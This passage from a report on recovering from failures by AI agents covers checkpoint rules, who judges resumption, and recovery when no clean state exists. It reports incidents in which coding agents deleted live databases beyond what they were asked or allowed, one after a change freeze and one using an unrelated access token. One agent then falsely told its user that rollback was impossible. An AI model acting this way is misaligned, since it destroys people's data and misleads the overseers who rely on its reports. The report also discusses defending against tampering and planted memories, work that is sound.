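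Zhang and Liu compared two rules for choosing a checkpoint in four scripted challenges and 20 pairs of runs with real files. In the scripted challenges, checkpoint B had either failed its check or passed it but been ruled out by the policy. In the runs with real files, a language model was told to leave something required, such as a heading or a citation, out of B. After each restore, the model repaired the file.

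| Challenge | Rule | Started from the permitted version | Restored exactly | Final result passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Newest saved | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Scripted | Newest supported | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Files | Newest saved | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Files | Newest supported | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

One rule always chose A and the other always chose B, as their definitions require. The last two columns are more informative because they are identical for both rules. A test that measured only exact restoration and final success would have shown no difference between the rules.

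A separate experiment measured how much work a checkpoint saves. When a task failed at its eighth and last step, starting over took 16 step attempts in total, while restoring the previous step took nine. Both rules did equally well here because the newest state was also supported, so the saving came from having a checkpoint and didn't depend on which rule chose it.

### Permission at the moment of failure

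When the system saved a version in these experiments, it also recorded whether that version was supported. A permanent label on each checkpoint would therefore have been enough, and the results don't show that anyone needs to judge the state again later.

A further study addresses this directly. It consists of six groups of three cases, and within each group the saved data are identical. Only the conditions at the moment of failure differ:

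| Condition at the failure | Is a saved state supported? | Is a next action allowed? | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still valid | Yes | Yes | Continue |
| The evidence has expired | No | No | Withhold |
| An external effect is unresolved | Yes | No | Withhold |

Zhang and Liu tested a system in which one program decided whether to continue and a separate process enforced the decision by issuing a single-use permission. They ran each of 18 cases twice. The program decided correctly in all 36 runs, choosing to continue in 12 and not to in 24. The enforcing process blocked all 84 attempts to get around it.

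Because Zhang and Liu supplied both the facts and the rules, the perfect score only shows that the software followed its instructions. But the three cases are a good argument against permanent labels. They share the same saved data but require different decisions, so no label attached at the time of saving could be right in all three.

They also tested what happens when someone tampers with the program that requests recovery. The altered program expanded the list of allowed actions, and the enforcing process carried out one of the additions. When the checker took its copy of the policy from the altered program, it found no mismatch and passed the run. When it used a copy that the caller had kept from the beginning, it found the discrepancy and rejected the run. Whoever judges a recovery therefore needs a copy of the rules that the agent cannot change. In both cases the unauthorized action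 had already happened, and rejecting the run did not reverse it.

### The agent as judge

Two incidents in July 2025 show why an agent's judgment may be unreliable when it decides whether a saved state is fit to resume from. The agent is still an obvious candidate to decide because it has the record of what it was doing and is already running when something fails.

In the first, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

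The agent's claim was easy to check. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature as including database changes, and NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users could restore backups with one click. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's claim, the data might have stayed lost even though a usable copy existed. Wrongly rejecting a saved state can do as much harm as wrongly accepting one. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system.

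The second incident involved Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands. The product manager Anuraag Gupta asked it to move some files into a new folder. The AI Incident Database's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes what went wrong:

1. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked.
2. The agent moved the files one at a time. Because the folder didn't exist, Windows gave each file the folder's intended name instead.
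3. Each file overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.
4. Gupta asked the agent to reverse its work, and it searched for the files in the folder that had never existed.

The agent's record no longer matched the disk, and the agent had used that record both to act and to plan the repair. A checkpoint of the agent's state would have preserved the false record. Gupta argues that the agent should have checked that the folder existed after trying to create it. Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this condition should attempt any repair, since it might do more damage.

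These two users' accounts do not show how often such failures occur, and they describe agents from 2025, which were much less capable than current ones. Some newer evidence is more favorable. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and office software. The agents resolved 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. On a set of web tasks, they resolved 66 of 201. Duan and colleagues conclude that outsiders should step in mainly when an agent is unlikely to recover by itself. Stepping in too early can interrupt a recovery that was about to succeed.

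Dokme and colleagues found much lower rates in their tests of agents that resumed just after an error. On average, their 12 models corrected 2 percent of errors without help. Telling them that an earlier action had been wrong, or even which one, left the average at 2 percent. A repair plan raised it to 11 percent. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21 percent without help and 43 percent with a plan. On customer-service tasks without a plan, it told the user about the error in 74 percent of runs, while no other model did so in more than 6 percent.

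The two studies' findings differ partly because they selected different errors. Duan and colleagues counted errors that an agent can often see on the screen, such as typing into the wrong field. Dokme and colleagues chose errors that still left something to repair, and many of these had produced a success message. An agent may therefore judge obvious failures reasonably well but be unreliable when a state looks fine.

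### Checks, other models and people

An automatic check is fast and applies the same standard every time, but it can only test what someone has specified. Waghmare and Sufi built a program that classifies an agent's action from declared recovery rules and then applies the operator's policy. The program doesn't make or test backups, so its result will be wrong if someone has deleted a backup but left the declaration unchanged. Other systems base the decision on one number. STRATUS, as described in *POLAR*, uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse an agent's repair.

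A separate language model can assess factors that no written rule covers. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let an agent request a rollback and give a reason, but not choose the checkpoint. A reviewer decides whether to go back, and a selector looks for the latest checkpoint before the cause of the problem. The reviewer also runs on a schedule, in case the agent doesn't detect that it is stuck.

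On simulated science tasks, the full method, which adjusted the interval between reviews to how urgent the situation seemed, succeeded in 76.8 percent of cases. The rate was 67.9 percent for an agent with no recovery method and 73.4 percent when only the agent could trigger a review. A version that combined the agent's requests with reviews at fixed intervals carried out more reviews and rollbacks but succeeded in only 69.0 percent.

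The agent, reviewer and selector all used the same underlying model, so the improvement did not come from using a stronger model as judge. But sharing a model could give them the same blind spots. A reviewer that reads only the agent's record would not have noticed that Gemini CLI's folder did not exist.

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rule-based checks with a model's judgment. The rules first approve low-risk actions and block high-risk ones, and a separate model judges the rest. If the model is uncertain, it assesses whether the action came from the user's wishes or from instructions planted by an attacker. If it finds an attack, the system rolls back. On average, the whole system reduced unsafe behavior by about 38 percent compared with no protection. But the model judges the action, not the earlier checkpoint, so its verdict does not establish that the checkpoint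 is free of the attacker's instructions.

An operator can know things that no record contains, for example that a supplier withdrew its prices this morning. Many products, including LangGraph, already leave the choice of checkpoint to people. But an operator who sees only "Resume?" and a button has little to judge by. Zhang and Liu suggest showing the operator a specific saved state and next action, along with what the checks covered and what remains unknown, but they did not test this with people.

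The people affected by the agent's action may know still more. The wholesaler's customer knows whether it has already promised the pumps to a builder. If it has, restoring the old price list could cause a problem even though it looks harmless. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving each action an identifier, so that people can find and contest it without access to the agent's console, and keeping the records long enough for them to do so. Customers can hardly approve every restore within seconds, so they are better placed to supply evidence beforehand or challenge the decision later, and the operator can pause the affected order until they reply.

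### Moving the problem into the policy

A skeptic could object that Zhang and Liu's system only shifts the decision to the policy that defines which states are supported and the checks that supply the evidence. If a manager approves a price list without noticing that it lists a 494.40-euro pump at 49.44 euros, the list will count as supported under the policy, and the system will resume from the wrong price even though it is working as designed.

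Zhang and Liu largely concede this. They supplied the rules and checks, but did not study who should write a policy, how to update it or what to do when two checks disagree. They call a starting point "trusted" if the stated evidence and policy support it, which does not guarantee that it is good. They argue in defense that an explicit decision can be inspected. After the mistake with the pump, the wholesaler could see who approved the list and which checks it had passed, then add a check for large price drops. This is an advantage over restoring the newest file without asking, but it helps only after the first mistake.

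They state other limits too. The file tests used short documents, four kinds of requirement and a single model, and every B was chosen because it failed. They never connected the part that restored files to the part that enforced permission at the moment of failure. They also did not compare their approach with existing checkpoint managers with similar safeguards, or measure the overhead of the extra checks.

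### What would show that a judge is reliable

Zhang and Liu suggest testing a judge on pairs of cases where the apparent failure is the same but one fact that matters differs. For example, an agent's request times out in both cases, but in the first nothing has happened outside the agent, while in the second a payment may have gone through. A good judge should allow a retry only in the first case. If it gives the same answer in both, it is responding to the error message and ignoring the possible payment.

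The test also needs cases where continuing is right and cases where stopping is right, with a separate error rate for each. In Zhang and Liu's 36 runs, a judge that always stopped would have been correct 24 times, and its overall accuracy would not show that it never resumed any work.

To find out whether the policy itself is good, researchers would need a standard that doesn't come from the policy. They could ask people who know the work to inspect each saved state without seeing the judge's decision or how the task ended. The failures should come from ordinary use. Every judge should get the same saved states and evidence, because otherwise a model that does better than an operator may simply have had more information.

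Sometimes nobody will know whether a saved state is fit to resume from. Dokme and colleagues tried to establish in advance whether each of their 129 errors could be fixed. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and could not tell for the remaining 57. Researchers who have the same difficulty with saved states cannot mark every decision right or wrong, but they can record whether the judge resumed anyway or asked for help.

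## When no earlier state is clean

Sometimes whoever judges the saved states has to reject all of them. The copies may be gone or may all contain the fault. The earlier version may have been unsafe too, the harm may have spread beyond what a restore can undo, or the system may have been broken before the agent touched it. The remaining options depend largely on which of these has happened.

### The copies are gone

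On April 24, 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the cloud provider Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

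Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's account. The two agree on how the agent got in but differ on most of the rest:

| Question | Crane, during the outage | Abdelwahab, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent get access? | With a Railway token made for managing web domains | With a Railway token stored on the user's machine |
| Why could the token delete a database? | Railway had no narrower tokens | Narrower tokens existed, but Railway did not make the choice obvious |
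| What happened to the backups? | They were on the same volume and went with it | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also kept off-site copies |
| What survived? | A backup three months old | All the data |

Both companies' accounts contradict Smith (2026), who writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud and then sought out the backups. The companies also agree that Railway recovered the data, which Crane announced on April 27. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. An incident record from the same day, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss", which was true over the weekend but not afterward.

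Over that weekend, PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup so that its customers could work, then helped them rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. These records were outside the company's systems, so the deletion had not erased them and a rollback could not have changed them. But they were incomplete, since a payment record may show who paid but not which car they were promised. They also conflicted with the old backup, because the payment service Stripe was still billing newer customers who had no account in the restored database.

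The recovered database ended on Friday afternoon, and any bookings the rental companies took over the weekend existed only in the restored copy, so someone probably had to merge the two.

Another Railway customer had lost a volume on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Yet Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters whether or not a customer has set up backups. "Permanent" may therefore have meant that Railway offered no way to undo the deletion, even if a copy existed. Before rebuilding, an operator should ask who else might hold a copy.

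According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the company now keeps a volume for 48 hours after a program asks to delete it, as it already did for deletions through its website. This helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on Friday evening, nobody may notice before it is permanently removed on Sunday evening.

If no copy turns up, people may still rebuild the work from its sources. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an October 2026 case in which an agent reportedly deleted a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, but the raw footage survived, so the season had to be cut again. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Nobody can compare the new cut with the old one, so its makers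 have to decide whether it is good enough to broadcast.

### The fault is older than its discovery

Suppose an attacker hides a program on the wholesaler's server on March 3, and someone finds it on June 10. The wholesaler has a backup for every day, but every backup since March 3 contains the program.

If the wholesaler can recognize the program, it can quickly find the newest backup that doesn't contain it. It tests the middle backup, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. For a hundred backups, this takes at most seven tests. But the tests detect only that program. If the attacker planted a second one in February, the March 2 backup passes the test but is still infected.

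The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (2016) that most targeted attacks in large campaigns use several well-hidden ways of keeping access. Even a backup from before the attack may be unsafe to run, because it contains the weakness that let the attacker in.

The guide works through a fictional data breach in which the recovery team rebuilds the servers but restores the data. Combined with its general advice, the procedure is roughly this:

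1. Investigators find out what the attacker wants and how the attacker keeps access. If the team starts restoring too soon, the attacker may notice and change tactics.
2. The team rebuilds systems in order of dependency, starting with the infrastructure. If it restored the directory of user accounts while the attacker still controlled an administrator's account, the attacker would be back inside.
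3. It restores the data from the last point that the investigation supports, after checking the backups on a separate system.
4. It replaces passwords and access tokens and closes the original weakness.
5. It keeps watching for signs of the attacker.

NIST acknowledges that full recovery is often impractical. For example, a company may be unable to work out which of its stored virtual machines are infected. NIST's guide suggests that the company could install controls that automatically identify infected machines in future, and then declare the recovery finished. The company would run the machines it has checked and monitor the rest.

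NIST's draft *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026) extends this work to manufacturers and is built around attack scenarios that the agency developed with industry. It starts from the premise that even layered defenses cannot eliminate every risk. NIST's two-page companion, the *Operational Technology Backup Quick Start Guide*, covers backup strategy for industrial equipment.

### What grows from a false memory

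An agent's memory can go wrong without an attacker. Suppose a manager at a wholesaler approves a 30 percent discount for one customer whose pumps arrived damaged. The wholesaler's agent wrongly notes that repeat customers get 30 percent off. The note goes into a weekly summary, the summary shapes a procedure for writing quotes, and a second agent copies the procedure. Fourteen weeks later, someone asks why margins have fallen.

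Deleting the note would leave the summary, the procedure and the copy in place. Ding and colleagues found that both of the usual ways of forgetting also leave information behind. Some systems let unused memories fade, but they remain stored and the right query can bring them back. Others let users delete a memory they can see, but not what the agent has derived from it.

Restoring the first agent's memory from before the note would remove all three entries, but it would also remove fourteen weeks of correct memories and leave the second agent's copy in place. The wholesaler therefore has to repair the descendants, meaning everything the agent or other systems derived from the false note.

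Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers on agents that learn from their own experience and found little evidence on this kind of repair. They recommend quarantining the false entry and recording where it came from and where it went before deleting anything, because deletion may destroy the evidence needed to find the descendants. In the wholesaler's case, the repair might go like this:

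1. Block both agents from using the note, but keep a copy of it.
2. Search the summaries, procedures, search indexes, permissions, saved plans and shared files for anything derived from it.
3. Correct, restrict or remove each descendant.
4. Ask the agents for quotes in situations that used to trigger the discount.
5. Let the agents resume learning, then repeat the test, in case a surviving copy recreates the rule.

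Suppose the wholesaler finds 12 descendants and repairs 11. It can say it has repaired 92 percent of those it found. If there were 20, it has repaired only 55 percent, but it cannot calculate this figure because it does not know about the other eight. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of recovery should cover only discovered descendants. It should also list those that nobody could reach or test, such as a copy in another company's system.

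This makes it harder to prove that a repair works than to prove that an attack works. A researcher can prove an attack with one path from the false entry to a harmful action, but to prove a repair, the wholesaler has to consider every path by which the entry could affect a later action.

The search also depends on records that many agents do not keep. Ding and colleagues point out that a summary can score well on recall while dropping the sources of its facts. If the weekly summary does not mention the note, nobody can trace the link between them, and the wholesaler can only search for similar wording.

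Existing tools handle parts of the problem. Chen and colleagues describe SafeEvolve, which tracks the results of an agent's learned skills and retires risky ones. In its tests, agents did not retrieve retired skills again, but this result did not cover other things derived from those skills. Another approach labels each memory with what it may authorize. In the AuthMem-Bench test, such labels reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9 percent to zero over 350 pairs of cases, with no loss in authorized tasks. A "this order only" label might have kept the manager's approval from becoming a rule, but it would not help the wholesaler find what was derived from an existing rule.

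### The old version is unsafe too

When new software fails, engineers often reinstall the last version that worked. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital tried this and made its problem much worse. The software routed stock orders and involved no AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

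Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones for the stock exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares bought or sold and stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with no working way to stop. Knight did not test Power Peg again after the move.

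In July 2012, Knight Capital installed new code for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag on each order that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers. When flagged orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

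While orders poured out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. The old code still on those servers read the flag the old way, so all eight servers could now start Power Peg.

| Code | Orders | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Before August 1, without the flag | Power Peg stayed inactive |
| New | From August 1, with the flag | The program worked correctly |
| Old | From August 1, with the flag | Power Peg sent orders without stopping |

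The old code had caused no trouble for years only because nothing had activated its faulty part. Removing the new code restored the old software, but Knight kept accepting the flagged orders that activated that part. To return fully to the previous day's state, it would have had to stop accepting those orders too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. It lost more than 460 million dollars and later agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle SEC charges (SEC, 2013).

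Copying the new code to the eighth server would have been a forward repair, which moves a system to a corrected state instead of an earlier one. That required a diagnosis, and Knight did not have one, although its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened. Without a diagnosis, the better choice was to disconnect the program from the exchanges, because that would have left it in a low-hazard condition whichever server was at fault. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when its technicians should disconnect it.

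### Old software and new data

An earlier version can also fail because the data have changed. Suppose the wholesaler's old shop program stores prices in cents and the new one stores them in euros. After a week, the new program starts losing orders, so the wholesaler reinstalls the old one. The old program reads a pump's price of 494 euros as 494 cents and offers the pump for 4.94 euros.

Restoring last month's data along with the program would fix the price but lose a week of orders. The wholesaler could instead convert the new data into the old format, but if the new program also records delivery times and the old format has no field for them, the conversion would lose them. Repairing the new program may then be the only way to keep all the data. The wholesaler could have avoided this by storing prices in both formats until it was sure it would not need the old program again.

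*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports an incident in which an old description of a database no longer matched its contents. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command that compares versions of the database's structure and mistakenly named the live database as the scratch copy, which the tool empties and rebuilds from a folder of instructions.

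All 22 tables lost their contents. The tables for blog posts and access keys did not come back even as empty tables, because the folder was out of date and did not mention them. Restoring the blog posts would have meant recreating their table first. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild parts of the site.

### The harm cannot be taken back

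Railway recovered PocketOS's data but could not undo the disruption on the Saturday before the recovery. Crane writes that people were arriving to collect cars from companies that had no record of them. A company could look for the booking in an email, apologize or give a discount, but the customer had still had to wait at the counter.

At Knight, even full compensation would have been hard to define. Its trades moved prices across the market, and the SEC found that some investors got worse prices and others better ones. Restoring everyone to where they would have been without the fault would have meant taking money from investors who had gained but done nothing wrong.

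If an agent reveals a secret, the best response depends on whether someone can make the secret worthless. A company can replace a password or access token so that the old one stops working, but it can't replace a customer's medical history or date of birth. In NIST's fictional breach, the attacker copies subscribers' personal and credit card details, and restoring the database doesn't remove those copies. The banks can cancel the cards, but the subscribers need to know what else the attacker has so that they can watch for fraud.

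Telling the people at risk is therefore part of the recovery. NIST recommends deciding in advance which staff will identify those individuals, so that the organization can notify them. It also warns that inaccurate or excessive information may do more harm than good, and that email may be unsafe if the attacker is still in the network. These warnings justify choosing words and channels carefully, but they are a weak reason to wait until the investigation is over, because a customer can cancel a card without knowing how the attacker got in.

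Physical harm leaves even fewer options. After the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, restoring earlier software could not undo her injuries. The remaining options were medical care, compensation, an honest account of what happened, and a change to prevent other cars from doing the same.

### The system was broken before the agent arrived

People often call in an agent because something has already failed. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo describes asking Railway's built-in agent to analyze a connection error. The agent deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 megabytes of backups of a live database, and set up an empty one. The state before the agent's work was faulty, but it would have been a good rollback target because a connection error is easier to fix than missing data.

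In other cases, undoing the agent's work brings back a worse problem than the one it fixes. Suppose strangers can read customers' addresses through a security hole in the wholesaler's online shop. An agent closes the hole but breaks the program that prints invoices. Restoring yesterday's version would fix the invoices but expose the addresses again. The wholesaler should keep the agent's change, write invoices by hand for a day and repair the printing program. If the agent had broken the shop's payment system instead, the wholesaler might have to take the shop offline, since neither version would be fit to run.

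The recorded-state view gives poor guidance when the state before the agent's mistake was already harmful for another reason. The operator then has to compare that harm with the harm from the mistake. This is easier if someone has written down what was wrong before the agent started. Otherwise, people may blame the agent for an old fault or restore the fault without knowing it.

In the forum case, read-only access would have been enough for the analysis the user asked for, and it would have prevented the deletion.

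### Is it still a rollback?

One position is that only repair is possible in all these cases, not rollback. Ding and colleagues come close to it when they conclude that no internal mechanism can repair an irreversible effect. Keeping the word "rollback" for a return to an earlier state also helps avoid misleading customers. If they hear that a company has "rolled back" a mistake, they may assume that nothing is left to deal with, even though a stranger still has their address.

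The other position is to define the target as any state that meets set conditions, even one that has never existed before. NIST leans toward this position. In its guide, it describes recovery as a matter of degree and asks organizations to set intermediate goals, criteria for finishing each stage and conditions for ending the whole effort. Recovery is then harder without a clean backup, but it still has a target. The new cut of the television season can meet every condition for broadcast even though the old one is lost.

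A company could choose conditions for ending its recovery that it already meets. NIST's example lets a company finish its recovery while some stored machines may still be infected. As with the rules for compensation, the conditions need to cover people outside the company, such as the customers who received wrong discounts. It also helps if someone other than the team under pressure to finish the recovery sets the conditions beforehand.

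The dispute is partly about words, but the two positions have different consequences for who may act. If everything after the failure is repair, each step needs its own permission, as a compensation does. Permission to restore backups does not include permission to rewrite quotes or contact customers. This is a sensible default for slow problems, but at Knight every minute spent waiting for approval would have cost about 10 million dollars. The position also leaves open when an agent should get its old permissions back, because repair by itself has no defined end.

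Conditions set in advance can settle both questions. Knight could have had a program compare the orders going into its router with those coming out, a control the SEC found missing. The firm could have authorized that program to disconnect the router, without asking anyone, as soon as the two no longer matched. Reconnecting could have required a stricter condition and a person's approval. The second position is therefore more useful for deciding who may act, even if the first gives customers a more accurate description of what happened.

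### Giving permissions back in steps

An agent need not regain all its permissions at once. When Lin and colleagues' security system rolls an agent back after an attack, it also restores the agent's memory, then lowers the level of risk allowed for the agent's tools. This limit has five levels, and the system raises it again after a period without trouble.

For the agent with the false discount rule, the wholesaler could set conditions like these:

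| Permission | Condition for returning it |
|---|---|
| Read the catalog and old quotes | The false note and its known descendants are in quarantine |
| Draft quotes | Test requests no longer produce the discount |
| Send quotes | A person has checked a sample, and the wholesaler has contacted affected customers |
| Save new procedures | Each new entry records its source |

The agent can help from the first step, for example by listing the quotes that used the discount. But it should not decide alone whether a condition holds, because its memory may still contain the fault.

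A period without trouble is weak evidence that no fault remains, since some faults rarely take effect. Chen and colleagues cite attacks in which a planted memory stays inactive until a particular event triggers it. An ordinary mistake can also stay inactive. If a surviving copy of the discount rule affects only the quarterly price review, the agent could work for two months without a single wrong quote. The wholesaler should therefore run a trial price review on a copy of the data before letting the agent send quotes again.

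## One failure judged by each definition

In this hypothetical case, a wholesaler's purchasing agent starts work at 9:00 and places one 500-euro order a minute. A fault makes it overlook some of the previous day's orders. When a buyer notices at 11:00, the agent has placed 120 orders, of which 80 are correct and 40 duplicate items already on order. The agent has recorded all 120 in the purchasing database, where staff have meanwhile made 300 valid edits of their own.

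| Duplicate orders | Number | What the wholesaler can still do, with the cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| Goods not yet shipped | 25 | Cancel before 15:00 (20 euros), have the supplier hold the order until noon tomorrow (5 euros), or accept the goods (100 euros) |
| Goods already shipped | 10 | Return them within 14 days (150 euros) or accept them (100 euros) |
| Delivery trucks that have already left, half empty | 5 | Nothing (500 euros) |

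Accepting duplicate goods costs 100 euros because the wholesaler has to store them and sell them at a discount. Retyping a lost edit takes two minutes, or 1 euro of someone's time. Twelve of the 300 edits contain promises to customers of early delivery of goods from the 25 unshipped duplicates. The comparison excludes the 2,500 euros spent on the trucks because nobody can recover that money.

### Five targets

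On the recorded-state view, the wholesaler stops the agent and restores the database as it was at 9:00. This takes minutes but erases the 300 edits, which cost 300 euros to retype. It also erases the records of all 120 orders, which the suppliers continue to fill. If nobody does anything else, the 35 duplicate orders for goods arrive and cost another 3,500 euros. On the next purchasing run, an agent that finds no record of the 80 correct orders may place them again, for 40,000 euros.

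On the compensation view, the wholesaler leaves the edits alone and cancels the 25 unshipped orders for 500 euros. It also needs an acceptable way to deal with the 10 that have shipped, and it keeps them because that costs 1,000 euros, while returning them would cost 1,500. The total cost is 1,500 euros. The 12 promises of early delivery stay in the database unless someone has written a rule that covers them.

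Under the no-action view, the target is a world without the duplicates. The wholesaler cancels the 25 orders, returns the 10 shipments and traces which edits relied on the wrong entries. Checking the 12 promises takes an hour and costs 30 euros, which brings the total to 2,030 euros. Even then the wholesaler can't fully reach the target, because the fees and the truck journeys would not exist if the agent had worked properly.

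On the low-hazard view, the wholesaler only has to stop the losses from growing. It withdraws the agent's permission to order, blocks automatic payments and asks the suppliers to hold the 25 orders, at a cost of 125 euros. This assumes the wholesaler counts lost money as harm, which some safety standards do not.

Under the reachability view, it needs the same holds, and it also copies the database and keeps the 10 shipments sealed so that they can still be returned.

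| View | Target | Lost | Cost | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded-state | Database as of 9:00 | 300 edits, 120 order records | 3,800 euros | Every order stands, and none is on record |
| Compensation | No unwanted order still open | Nothing on record | 1,500 euros | 10 surplus deliveries, 12 promises |
| No-action | As if the duplicates had never existed | Nothing valid | 2,030 euros | Fees and truck journeys |
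| Low-hazard | No further losses | Purchasing stands still | 125 euros so far | All 40 duplicates are undecided |
| Reachability | Cancel, return and accept all still possible | Purchasing stands still | 125 euros so far | All 40 duplicates are undecided |

### Where the targets fit together

The two cheapest results are not final. If the wholesaler pays for the holds and then forgets about them, the goods ship at noon the next day and the total rises to 3,625 euros. If it uses the time to decide on the compensation target, it pays 1,625 euros, of which 125 euros is for the overnight delay. Holding first and then compensating therefore works well.

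The compensation and no-action views agree on the 25 cancellations, the 80 correct orders and the 300 edits, but differ on whether the wholesaler should return the 10 shipments. Returning them costs 500 euros more than keeping them and brings the warehouse closer to the state it would have been in if the agent had not acted, but with no clear benefit to anyone.

Restoring the database conflicts with all the other targets, mainly because of timing. The buyer needs an order's number to cancel it, and the restore deletes those numbers. The wholesaler could still restore the database later if it first copied the current one, but it would then have little reason to.

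### Changing two facts

Suppose the buyer notices the fault at 9:05 instead. The agent has placed five orders, two of them duplicates, and staff have made 12 edits that do not depend on them. Neither duplicate has shipped, and the suppliers cancel free of charge within 15 minutes.

The compensation and no-action views now lead to the same target at no cost. Restoring only the database costs 212 euros, 12 for retyping and 200 for the surplus goods. Holding the two orders costs 10 euros, plus another 40 to cancel them if the free period ends in the meantime. A hold was a sensible first step after two hours, but after five minutes it is worse than canceling immediately.

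In the second change, the buyer again notices at 11:00, but the agent has told one of the 25 suppliers that its order is firm and urgent. The supplier has cut 300 euros' worth of brass to size, though the contract still allows cancellation for 20 euros. Trofimov and Novikov would call this phantom compensation, since the brass stays cut after the cancellation.

| Decision about this order | Total for the wholesaler | Loss for the supplier | Together |
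|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel it with the other 24, accept the 10 shipments | 1,500 euros | 300 euros | 1,800 euros |
| Accept it and the 10 shipments, cancel the other 24 | 1,580 euros | 0 | 1,580 euros |
| Cancel all 25, return the 10 shipments, pay for the brass | 2,330 euros | 0 | 2,330 euros |

Canceling costs the wholesaler the least, but completing one mistaken order costs the two companies the least overall. The no-action view leads to the most expensive option, and the brass is still cut. The compensation view allows either canceling or completing the order, depending on whether the wholesaler's rules protect suppliers who have relied on its word. A hold is a poor choice for this order because the supplier needs to know whether to keep cutting.

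### What to settle before the agent starts

The wholesaler could have answered most of these questions before 9:00, when nobody was in a hurry. For each tool, it needs to know whether it can restore what the tool changed, compensate for the change or do neither, and how long it has to act.

| Tool | Class | Deadline | While in doubt | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the database | Restorable, if nobody has relied on the entry | 30 days, while the log exists | Block payments based on the entry | Purchasing manager |
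| Order goods | Compensatable | Free for 15 minutes, 20 euros until shipping, then 150 euros for 14 days | Have the supplier hold the order | Buyer, up to a total of 1,000 euros |
| Book a truck | Compensatable, then irreversible | One hour, when the truck leaves | Ask before booking | Dispatcher |
| Message a supplier | Irreversible once the supplier acts on it | None | Keep the message in an outbox | Buyer |

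The deadline matters as much as the class, because the same tool can move from one class to another within an hour. A compensation works only if

```
time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel < deadline
```

If the dispatcher needs ten minutes to decide and cancel, someone has to check the truck bookings at least every 50 minutes. A buyer who checks every two hours will usually be too late, however good the cancellation procedure is. If nobody can realistically check often enough to meet the deadline, a person should approve the action beforehand.

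miclchen argues that nobody has yet compiled such a list for the 50 to 100 actions agents perform most often. Besides the time limit, it would record who may see an effect before someone reverses it, what else it sets off, and what the reversal costs. miclchen would have every purchase wait for a person's approval, and roughly estimates that reviewing 20 routine actions takes two to five minutes. At that rate, 120 orders would take 12 to 30 minutes. But the reviewer would catch the duplicates only if the screen also showed the previous day's orders.

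The holding condition need not be a complete stop. Tallam lists six responses that go beyond allowing or denying an action: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Narrowing would suit the purchasing agent, which could lose permission to place orders but keep permission to look them up and cancel them. Tallam's program makes each decision in a few millionths of a second, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents.

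The last column is necessary because the targets affect different people. Restoring the database erases everyone's edits from that morning, and canceling the brass order shifts a loss to another company. Without a rule, whoever starts a restore first decides for everyone affected. The buyer's limit should apply to the whole failure, since 40 small decisions can together exceed it.

### What the Model Context Protocol's labels cover

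The Model Context Protocol reference for Python programmers defines the protocol's four labels for a tool's behavior as follows:

| Label | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
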